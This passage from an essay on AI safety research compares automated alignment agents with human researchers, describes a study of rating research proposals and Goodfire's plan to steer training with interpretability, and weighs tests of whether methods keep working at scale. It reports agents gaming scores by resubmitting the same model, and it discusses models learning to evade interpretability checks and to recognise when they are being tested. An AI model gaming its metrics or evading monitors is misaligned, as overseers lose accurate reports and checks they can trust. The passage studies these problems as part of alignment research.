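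Chen and colleagues also paid 28 experienced safety researchers to propose methods for seven of the failures, with up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. On jailbreaks, for example, the best human idea closed about 10% of the gap and the agents' best closed 67%. The comparison favours the agents, because the people could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues therefore treat it as evidence for a division of labour in which people build the benchmarks and agents search for methods.

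This applies Sutton's point about search to alignment research. Each fix used a small, fixed amount of training, and the extra compute went into trying more fixes. So a method can be worth having without a scaling curve of its own, if a larger search can find a better one when that method stops working. But people had to identify the failures first, and the search stayed close to the published literature. On sycophancy, 98% of the proposals were versions of one known approach. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the gains survive long reinforcement learning on other tasks, and they note that agents have nothing to optimise when a failure has no benchmark.

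Agents also exploit measures. Chen and colleagues found that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same model to get a higher score by chance. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, which describes three projects at Arcadia Impact, reports that models sometimes cheated brazenly and often misunderstood what a metric was for.

Without a benchmark, somebody has to judge which research is worth doing, and this works much less well. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked ten safety researchers to rate research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. At first, a second researcher agreed with a given preference only 53% of the time. Agreement rose to 68% after the researchers discussed their ratings in pairs and Baig and colleagues kept only the most confident judgements. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals with clearly different ratings. Baig and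 colleagues estimate that an experienced researcher would match the preferred answer on 77% of these pairs.

The best AI model, Fable 5, scored 60% on 92 pairs, with a standard error of about five points, so its result is only just distinguishable from guessing. No other model that Baig and colleagues tested did clearly better than guessing. Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% with more reasoning, but the other four models they tested this way did not improve consistently. A LessWrong commenter on *TASTE* objected that neither the raters nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

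These results support both sides. If experts barely agree about unmeasured research, relying on their judgement instead of measurement is risky. But the filter would also rely on such judgement, because someone must decide whether a proposed measure captures anything important.

### Interpretability as a way to steer training

Researchers can try to develop a good measure for a field that lacks one instead of dropping the field. Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* proposes to do this for interpretability by using it to control what a model learns from each training example. A model trained on mathematics written in the style of a pirate learns both the mathematics and the style. Interpretability tools would break the update to the model's weights into labelled parts, and a person or another model would choose which to keep.

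Goodfire argues that this is "on the right side of the Bitter Lesson" because it puts more computation into training and doesn't hard-wire human ideas about how to solve problems. That is a reasonable reading of Sutton, because choosing what a model should learn is different from telling it how to recognise an edge or where to put a rook. But whether the approach scales is an empirical question, and the essay includes no scaling curve. Deleting the pirate part of each update fails because the model finds another way to learn the style. Goodfire reports that other algorithms avoid this problem, but so far mostly for fairly simple behaviour.

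The proposed measure is whether interpretability tools can make training produce the desired result. This is closer to what people want than reconstruction error. It works only where people can recognise the desired result, so it suits problems like verbosity better than hidden intentions. Using the tools in training could also ruin their value as an independent check, since a model might learn to evade them. Goodfire suggests training with one set of techniques and testing with another. In its work on hallucinations, it ran the detector on a frozen copy of the model, and the detector kept working through billions of tokens of reinforcement learning.

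### Three other filters

A milder rule would require developers to state when the method is likely to stop working and how they would notice. Reinforcement learning from human feedback can meet this requirement even though optimising harder eventually makes results worse. In the earlier invented example with *β* = 0.1, the true reward peaks at a KL divergence of 25. The developers could promise to stop there and collect new human judgements before going further. In practice they would need to estimate the peak from fresh ratings, since the true reward isn't available. They would also have to exclude work that people can't judge. Anthropic's warning about sudden changes with scale is a much weaker limit because it doesn't include the point at which the danger begins.

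Another option is to test a method on failures that its developers did not use to build it. The automated researchers' fixes pass a basic version of this test, since they worked on unseen benchmarks for all ten failures, but each benchmark covered the same kind of failure as the ones used in the search. A harder test would be to develop a method on nine kinds of failure and try it on the tenth. Success there would be better evidence that the method works on dangers nobody has listed yet. Held-out tests can also show that a curve is misleading, as when sparse autoencoders did worse than a linear probe on unfamiliar harmful prompts.

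The remaining alternative is to track a method across generations of models. Judging by the slopes Engels and colleagues reported, a method such as using a weak model to look for flaws in a stronger model's code might pass a test today and still fail on later models. A developer could repeat the test with every new model, but collecting more than a few data points would take a long time. If newer models are better at recognising when they are being tested, the trend will also look better than it should.

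Held-out failures are the best default test for techniques meant to change behaviour, because it is hard to do well on them by tuning to a known benchmark. A stated limit suits proofs and concepts, which have no behaviour to score, and a trend is essential whenever a weaker system has to supervise a stronger one. Dropping methods that lack a scaling measure still makes sense for proposals such as McAleer's, which would use a great deal of compute on the grounds that it will help. For any other method, the lack of a scaling measure is a reason to look for one of these other kinds of evidence, and to drop the method only if none can be provided.
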